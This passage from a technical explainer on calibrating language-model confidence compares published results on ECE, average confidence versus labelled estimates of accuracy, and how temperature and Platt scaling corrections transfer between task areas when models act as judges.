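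When accuracy is very low, the ECE limits average confidence from both sides more tightly. The ECE is $O + U$ and the gap is $O - U$, where $O$ and $U$ are the overconfident and underconfident parts. At an underconfident level, accuracy exceeds confidence by at most the accuracy itself, so $U$ can't be larger than overall accuracy. Hence

$$\text{ECE} - 2 \times \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \text{AC} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \text{ECE}$$

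Finlay and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems to give correct answers and calibrated confidences, then tested them on other subjects. One training method, CoCA-lite, has the model state its confidence before reasoning. Their own method, CALIBER, has the model state one confidence before reasoning and another after it. The first is trained to match the share of sampled answers that are right, and the second to match whether the answer the model gave is right. The ECE for CALIBER uses the second confidence. These are the results for their 30-billion-parameter model.

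| Test questions | CoCA-lite: accuracy (%) | CoCA-lite: ECE (%) | CALIBER: accuracy (%) | CALIBER: ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (source) | 82.8 | 2.3 | 81.7 | 2.2 |
| Hard exam questions (GPQA) | 61.4 | 19.0 | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 62.1 | 18.3 | 57.0 | 11.1 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 4.9 | 75.6 | 4.9 | 39.9 |

The two methods were almost equally well calibrated on mathematics. But an average confidence of about 80.5% would fit every CoCA-lite row, since it is 2.3 points below accuracy in the first row and above it by the full ECE in the other three. The model's confidence also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The model therefore probably stated about 80% for nearly everything, like the classifier that gave every skin photograph a confidence of 0.88. By the inequality above, the model's average confidence was still at least 71% when its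 accuracy fell to 5%.

With CALIBER, average confidence on the obscure facts was between 35% and 45%. This was much lower than the 79% to 84% on mathematics, but still at least 30 points too high. The low ECE on mathematics also makes both methods look slightly better calibrated than they are, because Finlay and colleagues chose which stage of training to report partly by its ECE on the same 1,000 questions.

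### How many labels the confidences are worth

Anyone who can label a few answers can estimate a model's accuracy from the share that are correct, instead of from average confidence. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) compares the two methods in an appendix, using three small Qwen models and seven multiple-choice tasks. Confidence was the probability of the chosen option, with no correction. For the labelled estimate, they drew 1, 4, 16 or 64 questions from a task and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the remaining questions. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

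| Model | Average confidence | 1 label | 4 labels | 16 labels | 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.8 | 39.9 | 17.6 | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.5 | 34.3 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.9 | 26.3 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

For the two Qwen3 models, average confidence gave a less accurate estimate of accuracy than four labeled examples did. For Qwen3.5-4B, its estimate was better than one from 16 labeled examples and worse than one from 64. The error of an estimate from labeled examples falls roughly with the square root of their number, so average confidence for Qwen3.5-4B was about as accurate as an estimate from 25 labeled examples per task.

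The Qwen3 models probably gave almost every answer a confidence close to 1. The gap, the ECE and the Brier score would then all be close to the error rate, and the three numbers are nearly equal, at about 33% for the smaller model and 24% for the larger. Average confidence would have been near 100%, with accuracies of about 67% and 76%. Because the confidences would barely vary, they would add almost no information to the labels in the corrected average described earlier.

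Cho and colleagues tested average confidence only with uncorrected option probabilities. Temperature scaling on labelled questions might have reduced the error considerably, so their comparison doesn't show how well average confidence can perform.

### Moving a correction from one task to another

A correction fitted on one task may not work on another. Afrin and Shihab tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), using language models as judges. A small model answered 40 questions in each of eight areas, including mathematics, programming, summaries and trivia. Judge models then stated the probability that each answer was correct. The average of those probabilities estimates the answering model's accuracy, not the judge's.

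Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections to 24 labelled answers from one area and applied them to 24 answers from another. They did this for every ordered pair of areas with each of eight judges, which gives 448 transfers. Their full study adds five judges and a second answering model, for a total of 1,176 transfers.

They tested temperature scaling, applied here to the log odds, and Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds by one fitted number and adds another.

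| Correction | ECE | Average change in Brier score | Transfers with a worse Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | – | – |
| Temperature, from one other area | 0.281 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, from all seven other areas | 0.271 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, from one other area | 0.371 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | 0.371 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Label-shift correction | 0.439 | +0.023 | 49% |
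| Temperature, from 16 target labels | 0.254 | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling did worse than temperature scaling, even though its added constant makes average confidence equal accuracy on the source data it was fitted on. In a fifth of the fits, the multiplier was almost zero, so every answer got nearly the same confidence, equal to the source accuracy. Using such a correction in another area means assuming that accuracy is the same there. Temperature scaling can't build in the source accuracy this way. It mostly moved extreme scores towards 0.5, which helps wherever a judge is overconfident.

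Importance weights made no difference because a classifier could tell the areas apart almost perfectly from the question text, the same problem as with the two hospitals' cameras. The label-shift correction worked on artificial data with a true label shift but made the judges worse on average in these transfers.

The ECEs in this table overstate the miscalibration. Each one comes from 24 answers in four bins of six, and with so few answers, even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.13 to 0.16 by chance. The table doesn't give average confidence, so we can't say how much each correction improved the estimate of accuracy.

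The difference in accuracy between the two areas did not reliably predict which transfers would fail. With Platt scaling, the correlation between that difference and the change in Brier score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. The correlation was 0.09 when a second model supplied the answers. Measuring the difference also requires labels from the target area, and Afrin and Shihab found that 16 such labels were more useful for fitting a new temperature.

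Platt scaling fitted in one area and applied to another could do more harm to better judges. With four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the average Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.232 to 0.284. Fitting Platt scaling on 16 labels from the target area instead lowered the average to 0.180 and made no transfer worse.
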